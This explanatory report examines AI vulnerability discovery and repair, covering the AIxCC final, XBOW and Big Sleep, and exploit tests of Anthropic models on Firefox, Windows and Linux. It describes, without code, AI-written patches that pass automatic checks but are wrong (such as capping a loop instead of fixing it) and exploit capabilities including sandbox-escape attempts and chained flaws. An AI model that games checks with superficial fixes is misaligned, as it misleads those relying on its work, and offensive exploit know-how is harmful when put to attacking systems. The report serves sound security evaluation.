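The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). DARPA originally gave the total as 70, so Axios reported rates of 77 and 61 per cent. An editor's note in DARPA's release later corrected the total to 63, but DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from late September, still used 70. The lower total is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues also count 63 in the organisers' database. The release also wrongly describes 68 per cent as the share of identified flaws that teams patched. The correct share is 80 per cent (43 of 54).

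In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. The systems surely improved, but the challenges, budgets and rules changed too.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task. In the podcast, Kathleen Fisher, who directs the DARPA office responsible for the contest, called this the cost of each successful task. The figure is hard to reproduce. The teams spent about $355,000 in total, enough for more than 2,300 tasks at $152 each, but the study lists only 590 submissions, right and wrong, excluding duplicates. That is about $600 per submission. Duplicates may explain the difference, since Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw.

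Team Atlanta, the winner, proved 43 flaws and spent about $2,400 on computing and language models for each one, including the cost of repairing most of them. This excludes the cost of developing the system. Each finalist received $2 million for development in the year before the final, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

### How much did reliability matter?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stability of the systems accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta kept scoring in all seven. Wireshark probably triggered the slowdown, because its 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which could crash a system that managed disk space poorly. This explanation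 remains a hypothesis because the teams chose which logs to send to the organisers, and those logs don't establish the cause.

Team Atlanta built most of its lead from the third phase onwards. The later challenges included Wireshark, systemd and Shadowsocks, where a fuzzer could find most of the planted flaws. The organisers designed these challenges to test repair and duplicate handling, so finding the flaws was not meant to be hard. Atlanta therefore pulled ahead largely on flaws that its rivals could probably have found if their systems had been working normally.

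Most of the other systems also had serious faults:

- 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta, but a bug in how its system submitted patches cost it most of its patch points. It finished sixth.
- Shellphish's system had the wrong budget settings for its language models.
- Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered.
- Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, without raising any alarm.

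Team Atlanta came close to a worse failure. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, says in the podcast that the team discovered a serious fault in its system six hours before the deadline and had to fix it. He says a single line of code might have ruined the whole entry.

Theori's system had the same trouble staying active, but it lost second place because of inaccurate submissions. Before the accuracy penalty, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220. The organisers had accepted only 62 per cent of Theori's PoVs and 32 per cent of its patches, so it lost 16.3 points to the penalty. Theori finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

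Most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Theori also earned more points per dollar than any other team, so its low accuracy probably reflects its submission strategy more than its ability to repair code.

A low score could reflect weak methods, an outage or a poor strategy, and no one can tell which from the surviving records. Lacrosse's 9.6 points are therefore almost no evidence about its methods. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, says in the podcast that the scoreboard is "not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today". He had reason to be kind to every team, but the record of breakdowns supports him. Reliability is still worth measuring, because a system that stops after two days can't be left unattended. A high score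 is more informative than a low one, because a system has to find and repair flaws to earn it.

Most of the study's 21 authors were contestants, including ten from Team Atlanta, so they had a stake in its conclusions. But they had access to the full database and discussed the results with all seven teams, and the paper later passed peer review at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The paper also credits Team Atlanta's win mainly to staying online, a less flattering explanation than it might have given.

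### What could standard tools have done?

The contest's records do not show whether a system failed on a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it broke down, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control experiment. They tried standard techniques on the 63 planted flaws under good laboratory conditions to learn which ones a working system should have been able to handle.

The researchers tested discovery with plain parallel fuzzing, which runs many copies of a fuzzer at once without a language model. Each run lasted up to six hours per harness on 16 processor cores. They tested repair by giving two AI agents a proof of vulnerability (PoV) and the crash report for each flaw. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and proposes a patch. The researchers ran everything three times and counted a flaw as solved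 if any run succeeded.

| | Planted flaws found | Planted flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| Seven contest systems together | 54 | 43 |
| Parallel fuzzing | 34 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | Not tested | 31 |

The standard tools had an easier task. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, and they gave the agents a working PoV every time. No tool had to divide its time among dozens of challenges. However, the contest's 54 is the combined total for seven systems. Team Atlanta, the most productive, proved 43 flaws, and that count may include some real flaws as well as planted ones. A single system's advantage over the fuzzer was therefore smaller than the gap between 54 and 34.

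The researchers conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have ranked in the top three, but this is an estimate because nobody entered such a system. Both the fuzzer and MultiRetrieval came from Team Atlanta's own system, though the researchers chose techniques that every finalist had put effort into. MultiRetrieval ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its result is weak evidence of what coding agents can do in late 2026.

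The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, and six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of these. The gain was largest in Java, where the fuzzer found only 4 of 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C. Java programs often take a structured file as input, such as a PDF or a spreadsheet, which is hard for a fuzzer to produce, as database queries were for AFL. A language model can read the program's code, work out the format and write a valid file.

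Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta-scan challenges, where the list of recent changes gave a strong hint about where to look. Google's researchers had given Big Sleep a similar hint for SQLite. Other flaws lay behind a check that random inputs rarely pass, such as a requirement that text match a certain pattern.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team used little more than basic fuzzing and language models to find flaws, and all three found several that the fuzzer missed. This is reasonable evidence, but the direct test would be to run the same systems without the language models, which the researchers did not do because of the cost.

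Both the fuzzer and the contest systems missed some flaws. Triggering two flaws in curl required an input that had gone through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, and the language models' small errors accumulated over those steps. In the PDF library PDFBox, several flaws made the program hang. Once a fuzzer had found the easiest of these, it kept triggering that one and seldom got past it.

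The systems patched 43 flaws, including 16 that neither agent could repair. At least one agent could repair the other 27, as well as nine flaws that the systems failed to patch. One of those nine was in Wireshark. MultiRetrieval repaired it in the laboratory, but during the final Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

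Human review greatly reduced the agents' totals. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but two experts found 20 of them wrong, or 38 per cent. They rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57, or 46 per cent. Claude Code's repair rate for the planted flaws fell from 84 per cent to 52 per cent after the review. Checking each agent's patches took about a week of one person's time.

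One wrong patch was for libavif, a library that reads and writes images. It stopped the crash but mishandled the neighbouring pixels that each pixel's colour depends on, so images had the wrong colours along their edges. The functional tests passed because they didn't cover this.

Another common mistake involved infinite loops. The agent limited how many times the loop could repeat instead of correcting the error that kept it going. The program stopped hanging and the PoV no longer worked, but the error was still there.

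Repair researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks, whether or not it is correct. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, use the term in describing Team Atlanta's repair system, which aimed mainly for plausible patches because software cannot reliably check correctness in large programs. In the final, this system successfully patched 31 of the 43 flaws that Team Atlanta had proved. (The total of 43 planted flaws patched by all seven teams is a coincidence.)

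The more accurate contest systems had lower error rates than the two agents. The organisers rejected 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits'. The comparison is rough, because the agents tried to repair all 63 planted flaws, while each contest system mostly worked on flaws it had found itself and could hold back doubtful patches. Shellphish's system, for example, filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting anything, and all 11 patches it submitted were correct. At the other extreme, the organisers rejected 77 per cent of the Fuzzing Brain team's patches.

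The accurate systems tended to test each patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzz the repaired program or ask a language model to criticise the patch. Any of these may have helped, but the study did not measure the effect of each.

Researchers now use the contest's flaws as a benchmark. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares ten agent configurations on 63 crashes from the final, and *Prism* (2026) reports a repair system that fixed 77 of 92 contest flaws. A total like this is hard to interpret without knowing whether people reviewed the patches, because the experts rejected so many plausible ones.

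### What happened to the real flaws?

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's release reports 18 of these, 12 in Java programs and six in C, along with 11 patches. The program's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, counts 27 candidate flaws.

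None of these sources explains why the counts differ. DARPA announced its count at the end of the contest, before outside engineers had checked the findings. The total also depended on how the organisers grouped the crashes, so later checking could easily have changed it. The study's 25 is the better count of distinct flaws found in the contest, and Woeste's 27 is the number that outsiders reproduced.

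Woeste works for OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software and helped handle the disclosures. OSTIF hired the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce each finding so that maintainers wouldn't receive unconfirmed reports. Ada Logics reproduced all 27. The people coordinating disclosure then sent the findings to the maintainers privately, in several cases with a patch from one of the contest systems, and kept the details secret until a fix was available or 90 days had passed.

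Maintainers might not treat a flaw as a security problem even if it could be reproduced. Apache POI, for example, warns its users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when it processes a document. A contest system could earn points for an input that caused an exception, but POI's maintainers would not count it as a vulnerability. Other flaws had disappeared before the engineers examined them because the projects had changed the code. Google's fuzzing service had already found another flaw, which had not yet been fixed. Woeste does not say how many flaws fell into each group, so the number that maintainers accepted as new vulnerabilities is unknown.

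At least one patch passed a stricter test than the contest's. Team Atlanta's system repaired a real flaw in PDFBox, and the team later found that the project's maintainer had adopted an identical patch. This is good evidence that the patch was correct, because the maintainer would have to deal with any problems it caused.

### After the contest

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to reward finalists for using their systems on important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of the money.

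Individual teams have published their own totals, but these probably overlap with DARPA's total and shouldn't be added to it. FuzzingBrain, the project of the fourth-place team, reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The team rated 22 of its findings as high or critical severity.

Maintainers of the printing system CUPS and the data library Apache Avro fixed flaws within days, while the maintainers of BlueZ, the Linux software for Bluetooth, had not yet fixed any of five. The confirmed total may overstate the number of exploitable flaws, because two of the six CUPS findings appear, from their names, to be mistakes in fuzzing code. Fixing those mistakes is useful, but attackers can't exploit them because users never run the test code.

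Woeste reports that 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other programs. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of these and confirmed another eight. These results are stronger evidence of practical value than the discovery of planted flaws, because the software was real and maintainers judged some of the findings, but they are weaker evidence about the systems that competed, because the teams have kept changing them. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the teams had to adapt their systems to write reports for human readers and to handle a wider range of inputs than the contest required.

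All seven teams released their code, but Fisher was too optimistic in saying in the podcast that people could "just go download and start using this". More than half a year after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". They depended on the contest's cloud services, which no longer existed, and Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines. Three teams had released versions that could run on a single computer, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system that way. Trail of Bits, one of the three, has a version that runs on a laptop. But no one could easily combine one system's fuzzer with another's repair tool.

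Chin and colleagues, several of whom had competed for Team Atlanta, built a common framework to solve this problem. They moved parts of the winning system into it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. In April, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, was taking on the framework. FuzzingBrain has since joined the framework at the foundation.

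Most of the published discoveries still come from the teams that built the systems. DARPA particularly wanted to help operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work in their environment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with a US health department project to find flaws in medical devices, but it built an entirely new system for that work.

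## How much of the work did the AI do alone?

In all three cases, software did most of the searching, but people chose where it searched and did other work before or after the search. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them. Google's researchers chose SQLite as Big Sleep's target and judged how serious the bug was. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, nobody was allowed to help a system once the round had begun, but the organisers had already prepared the programs for testing. Only the contest had outside rules against human help, so for XBOW and Big Sleep, readers depend on what the developers chose to publish.

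### Who did each step?

Finding and reporting a flaw takes six steps, and either people or software can do each one. In the clinic's case, they might look like this:

1. Choosing the target: someone decides to test the clinic's website.
2. Preparing it: someone opens a test patient's account and gives the AI system the password.
3. Searching: the system tries requests until one returns a stranger's record.
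4. Confirming: someone checks that the record really belongs to another patient.
5. Judging severity: someone works out how much harm an attacker could do.
6. Reporting: someone writes to the clinic.

| Step | XBOW on HackerOne | Big Sleep on SQLite (2024) | AI Cyber Challenge final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Staff helped to interpret programme rules and built the software that ranked targets | Researchers chose SQLite and filtered its recent code changes | Organisers chose the programs |
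| Preparing it | People supplied a web address and, if necessary, login details | Researchers supplied a debug build and wrote the instructions | Organisers supplied harnesses and build tools |
| Searching | The system, with engineers adjusting it when it got stuck | The agent | The system |
| Confirming | Validators, then staff | The agent, then researchers | The system, then the organisers |
| Judging severity | Programme owners | Researchers | Nobody, because severity earned no points |
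| Reporting | Staff reviewed reports before submission | The agent drafted a summary, and researchers reported the bug | The system submitted its findings to the contest, and people told maintainers about real flaws |

### XBOW

XBOW says its product is "fully autonomous" and "requires no human input". The same post mentions several things that people did. HackerOne programmes often publish their rules in a form that software can't easily read, so XBOW used language models and "some manual curation" to work out what it was allowed to test. This did not always succeed, and one programme removed XBOW because its rules barred "automatic scanners". According to pwnkit, HackerOne's Code of Conduct makes such a ban binding however good the findings are.

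XBOW's staff also decided what makes a target promising. They built ranking software so that nobody had to pick each website by hand, but it relied on their judgement about which signals mattered, including login forms, firewalls and the number of reachable pages.

XBOW's chief executive, Oege de Moor, gave CyberScoop a more qualified account. He called the system "completely autonomous" but added that "you need to decide what you point it at". Someone gives it a web address and perhaps login details or other settings, and it then works unaided until it reports its findings, which people then validate. De Moor also said that a task taking more than 100 attempts is a sign that engineers need to adjust the model. He did not say how often this happened during the HackerOne campaign.

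The two accounts are consistent if "no human input" refers only to the search. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told CyberScoop that XBOW seemed to be "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is a narrower claim and fits the published facts better.

The final review is harder to assess. XBOW says its findings were "fully automated" and that its security team reviewed them to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. That policy requires a human expert to confirm each finding. The requirement may be temporary, since Prins writes in *Welcome, Hackbots* that hackbots must not run fully autonomously "yet". The policy also makes the operator responsible for what the hackbot does and gives the operator any bounty.

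XBOW's acceptance rate mainly measures the system if its reviewers approved almost everything. If they rejected many false findings, the rate also reflects their work. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing how many findings the reviewers rejected.

### Big Sleep

People did more of the preparation for Big Sleep. According to Google Project Zero, the researchers removed trivial and documentation-only changes by hand, then gave the agent a recent code change to start from. They also supplied the debug build, which made success easy to recognise.

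Team Atlanta had not picked SQLite as a target when its system found the bug that inspired Google. Team Atlanta's *Vulnerability Analysis* says the team entered the semifinal without knowing that SQLite would be one of the programs.

But the researchers did not lead Big Sleep to the bug, and the search seems to have been largely the agent's work. Google says the bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. The agent decided which functions to read and wrote its own tests. The researchers say that even with an explanation of the flaw, they did not find it easy to see how to trigger it, and that the agent seemed to know "a lot more about SQLite than we do".

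After the crash, people took over again to judge the bug's severity and report it.

Google published excerpts from the agent's log, including text the agent wrote, which is more than XBOW provided in its leaderboard post. But the excerpts come from one successful run and leave out several steps. They don't show how many runs failed, or whether the researchers changed the instructions after a failure. The excerpts could look the same whether the agent succeeded on its first attempt or after weeks of adjustments, which would require much more human attention.

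### The AI Cyber Challenge

The contest barred systems from receiving "any human assistance" while they were finding and patching flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024). *AIxCC recap* (lkmidas, 2025) explains that the only communication during a round was between the organisers' software, which sent out the tasks, and the team's system, which responded to them. The final ran this way for about 143 hours.

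DARPA did not rely on the teams' promises. Its guide to the final sets out several controls:

- The organisers did not reveal the target programs before the round.
- They cut off each team's access to its cloud account when the round opened, and planned to restore it within seven days of the close.
- The systems could reach only the contest's software, approved language models and the resources they needed to build and run the programs.
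- Any attempt to get around these limits was grounds for disqualification.
- The systems had to record their use of language models, and the organisers could audit the results.

The failures in the final are further evidence that nobody intervened. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered, although the engineers had every reason to restart it. The winners, Team Atlanta, wrote that they "simply hoped" their system would run as intended.

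The organisers had nevertheless done important work in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 24 projects came with 301 harnesses. A harness is like a script that opens the clinic's patient form and submits it, so the tester only has to decide what to type. The organisers also supplied tools for building each program and running its harnesses, which can be difficult with unfamiliar software.

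Five further challenges had no harness, and DARPA treated them as unscored research. The final therefore provides no scored evidence that the systems could prepare a program themselves. Nobody intervened during the round, and Zhang and colleagues describe the final as "fully autonomous". But they also list "full autonomy" as a goal for future contests, by which they mean systems that write their own harnesses and handle any build process.

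Each team could spend up to $135,000. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) puts the finalists' budget at $1,000 or more per challenge, compared with $100 in the semifinal. The finalists spent only about 38 per cent of their available budget. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they spent $82,000 on language models, and their systems sent those models 1.9 million queries, an average of nearly four per second over the round. Nobody could have approved every step at that speed, but an engineer could have helped at a few important moments, so DARPA's limits on access were necessary.

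### Was it the AI that did the work?

A system can work without people and still owe much of its success to them. The finalists' engineers had a year to put their expertise into software. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits divided the task into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. Five teams also collected example inputs beforehand to give their fuzzers a head start. This is normal engineering and broke no rule, but it makes the results evidence about complete systems and not about language models alone. (AI also did some of the engineering, since the Fuzzing Brain team had language models generate more than 90 per cent of its code.)

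Some of the automated work involved little AI. The system built by 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, with language models in supporting roles such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. It still earned the second-most points for proofs of vulnerability. A flaw found under the contest's rules was therefore found without human help, but not necessarily by a language model.

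### Why acceptance can't certify autonomy

The clinic's staff can confirm the flaw by sending the request in the report, and that request works the same no matter who or what found the flaw. Their acceptance of the report therefore supports the claim that the flaw is real, but it provides hardly any evidence of how the flaw was found.

Most judges have no reason to ask how much of the work an AI did alone. Prins advises programmes to consider the quality of a finding instead of how somebody found it, and to "treat AIs like humans". HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* explains that, under the updated Code of Conduct, researchers are responsible for a report's quality whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. GitHub's *Raising the bar* similarly tells finders to validate their results whatever tools they use. These policies are sensible for a company that wants to repair its software,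 but they mean that programmes accept a valid report whether or not a human helped the AI.

HackerOne's rule on hackbots requires a person to check every report, so even a perfect record on HackerOne can't demonstrate complete autonomy. If an operator ignores the rule, the accepted reports may look exactly the same as ones a person checked.

Some organisations ask about AI, but not in a way that would show how much of the work it did alone. After receiving many inaccurate AI-written reports, the developers of Django, a widely used framework for building websites, began requiring reporters to state which AI tools they used and for what, such as analysis or writing the exploit (policy quoted in Willison, 2025). The answers could be useful, but they are self-reported, and reporters do not have to say how much time people spent. Bugcrowd requires accounts with ten or more invalid reports to prove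 that an individual owns and operates them, but this does not show who or what found the flaws.

The same problem affects more prestigious forms of acceptance. When Microsoft credited XBOW with reporting a critical flaw in March 2026, it confirmed that the flaw was real, but the claim that XBOW's system had found it autonomously came from XBOW. Google's own accounts of CVE-2025-6965 differ on how much credit the agent deserves.

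### What better evidence would look like

Rules like DARPA's are the strongest evidence because they prevent people from helping and don't depend on anyone to admit it afterwards. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) also required every finalist to publish its system's code within two weeks of the final, and the public AIxCC archive links to that code. Readers with enough expertise can therefore check whether a system has any step at which a person must act. The rules exempted commercial products that a system relied on, so the published code does not include the commercial language models.

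Published logs could provide similar evidence for work outside a contest, but only if they included all failed runs, human instructions, changes to the system between runs and findings that reviewers rejected. Even the contest's logs were incomplete, because the teams chose which ones to send. The contest's evidence of autonomy is still good because it rests mainly on the access controls.

It would also be useful to know how many hours people worked, but neither XBOW's leaderboard post nor Google's account of the SQLite bug gives a number. FireCompass's published budget comes closer, since it covers human oversight. Zhang and colleagues' laboratory experiment with patches suggests how much a cost figure can leave out when it excludes human work. Model fees were $119.53 for Claude Code's patches and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval's, but each set also needed a week of checking, which would cost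 several times as much at almost any professional salary.

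## How far is an accepted bug from a working exploit?

An accepted bug can be one request away from a working exploit, like the clinic's flaw, or it may never lead to one, like many crashes. In early 2026, an Anthropic model that had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser produced only two exploits in several hundred attempts. A newer model did far better a month later, so the distance also depends on the AI system. It also depends on which of the software's defences the testers leave on.

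### What lies between a crash and an attacker's gain

A crash shows that an input made the program do something it shouldn't. An attacker wants to choose what the program does instead, which requires control over the fault. For example, if a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it, but the attacker can't influence what it writes or where, the program will probably just crash.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded crashes by degree of control on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. They ran Anthropic's models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 caused many crashes at the first two steps but reached the third step only once each. Mythos Preview caused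 595 crashes at the first two steps and a handful at the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs. Fewer than one in 50 of its crashes reached the top of the scale.

Some real flaws offer an attacker very little. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, the video program whose developers had complained about Google's reports. They say the error lets an attacker overwrite a few bytes, but they expect it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so they doubt that it reaches rung 3.

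Modern software also has defences that limit the damage from bugs nobody has found yet. One randomises where a program's parts sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what is there. Another, the sandbox, runs risky code, such as a web page's scripts, in a process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process still can't read the user's files. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a single bug of high or critical severity is usually not enough to compromise the browser.

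Researchers had previously reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block them all. When Mozilla's engineers read the AI system's logs, they saw that the system had tried many times to escape using that weakness and that the new design had stopped it.

Because of such defences, attackers often have to combine several flaws, such as one that lets them read memory and another that lets them change it. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine, starting from an ordinary user's account. The model also found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them.

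An accepted report may cover only one part of such a combination. Several of the Firefox bugs Mozilla has published let an attacker escape the sandbox, and the reports assume the attacker already controls the process inside it. Mozilla lets the AI system simulate that control by altering Firefox's code in the sandboxed process. Mozilla's bug bounty programme has similar rules, so a finder can presumably earn a bounty for a sandbox escape without also finding a way to take over the process.

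Occasionally one flaw is enough for a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. The defences that normally prevent this happened not to apply. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the code, and that only the attempt to exploit it showed otherwise. An expert arguing at rung 3 can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how exploitable a flaw is.

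### Why web flaws start higher up the ladder

Exploiting the clinic's flaw takes none of this work because the website itself returns the record. An attacker who wanted every patient's records would only need to repeat the same steps.

Many of XBOW's reports on HackerOne were similar. The test script in its cross-site scripting reports only displayed a message, but a harmful script would have run the same way, so the proof is at rung 4 or just below it. An agent that reads a protected file from a company's server has clearly reached rung 4. The timing test for databases strongly supports rung 3 but nothing higher, because the agent takes no data.

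Accepted XBOW reports were therefore usually closer to working exploits than the SQLite crash or the AI Cyber Challenge's proofs of vulnerability, which only had to make a program fail. HackerOne's rules against going further than proving a bug often kept XBOW from getting closer to a full exploit. But a flaw can be easy to exploit without being serious. For example, a script that runs on a page where nobody logs in may be a complete exploit and still gain an attacker almost nothing.

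Carlini and colleagues also report web flaws that let strangers make themselves administrators or log in without a password. As XBOW found, confirming such flaws is harder than exploiting them. The opposite is true of memory errors, because a sanitizer quickly shows whether the bug is real but gives little information about how to exploit it.

The gap is also narrow for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The models had to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75 per cent more than the next-best model. It succeeded far less often at exploiting memory errors.

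### Firefox: one model finds and then exploits

Work by Anthropic and Mozilla allows a direct comparison between finding bugs and exploiting them. Over two weeks, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 scan nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that 22 of the reports, about one in five, described vulnerabilities, and that Mozilla had rated 14 of these high-severity. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 reports described real bugs, though Anthropic had said that some were not relevant to security.

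The researchers then asked the same model to exploit the bugs it had found. An attempt succeeded only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the test machine, as an attacker would. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and two succeeded. Both worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, above all the sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding them cost about a tenth as much.

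Anthropic soon had to revise that assessment. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how its engineers turned the experiment into a standard test. They sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each, for a total of 250. The sandbox and similar defences were again off. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 attempts, or 72 per cent, and gained partial control in another 29.

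That success rate is a poor measure of how many of the bugs could be exploited, because nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. The researchers removed the crashes caused by those two bugs and ran the test again. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview is therefore very good at recognising the most promising bugs in a set of crashes, but most of the crashes remained unexploited. Sonnet 4.6 did better once the two easiest bugs were gone. Anthropic suspects that it had been identifying them as good candidates and then using up its attempts on them without success.

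Meanwhile, Mozilla's engineers were using Mythos Preview to search Firefox. They fixed 271 bugs that it had found in Firefox 150 and rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla thus accepted the bugs and, unlike SQLite's developers, explicitly classed them as security problems. But a high rating is not evidence of a working exploit. Mozilla assigns it based on the type of memory error that a sanitizer reports, assumes that anyone with enough time could exploit such an error, and generally doesn't build exploits to check. Mozilla says this avoids dismissing a dangerous bug by mistake and leaves its engineers more time for repairs.

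Mozilla's policy is reasonable for a company with hundreds of bugs to fix. Under it, the 180 high-severity bugs reach rung 2 and are generally presumed to reach rung 3, which does not establish that there are 180 ways into Firefox.

### How quickly is the gap closing?

A later experiment counted flaws instead of attempts, which avoids the problem of the two easy bugs. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on flaws whose fixes were already public. The researchers gave each model the fix and asked for an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, then for an exploit. On Firefox, the exploit had to read a secret file that scripts can't normally reach. On Windows, it had to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

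| Flaws | Model | Flaws crashed | Flaws exploited | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | Engine tested on its own, outside the browser |
| 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | Engine tested on its own, outside the browser |
| 21 in the Windows kernel | Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | On |
| 21 in the Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | On |

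Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were nearly equal at causing crashes. On Windows, Opus 4.8 triggered crashes from 15 flaws and Mythos Preview from 18, but only Mythos Preview produced an exploit. They would have looked similar in a test that counted only crashes.

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model fees, or roughly $120 each. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each, so the second stage cost about 16 times as much per success. These figures exclude the cost of discovery, because the models had the fix to guide them.

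Real attackers can use that guidance too. A public fix shows where the flaw was, and in the Firefox cases it appeared a median of 19 days before users could install the repaired version. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. A maintainer's fix can therefore help attackers build a working exploit before users have updated.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. They think Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do in a reasonable time. If so, a software maker's opinion at rung 3 may become outdated as AI systems improve.

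Anthropic built and graded these tests itself. The academic benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym provide a partial check because outside researchers designed them, but Anthropic ran its own models on both.

ExploitBench is Lee and Brumley's set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, tested with the engine's own sandbox on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run code of its choice. Lee and Brumley's study reported 18. The new count is higher because it combines ordinary runs with runs in which the software prompted the model to use its full time. Lee and Brumley verified the results. A success is like taking over one browser tab, so the attacker would still need another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

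The reliability of one of these exploits impressed Lee. The known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. This matters to attackers, who may get only one try before someone notices. Lee had once discussed the approach the model used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's engine and other programs. Its standard setting turns the defences off. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if exploits that used a different flaw are included.

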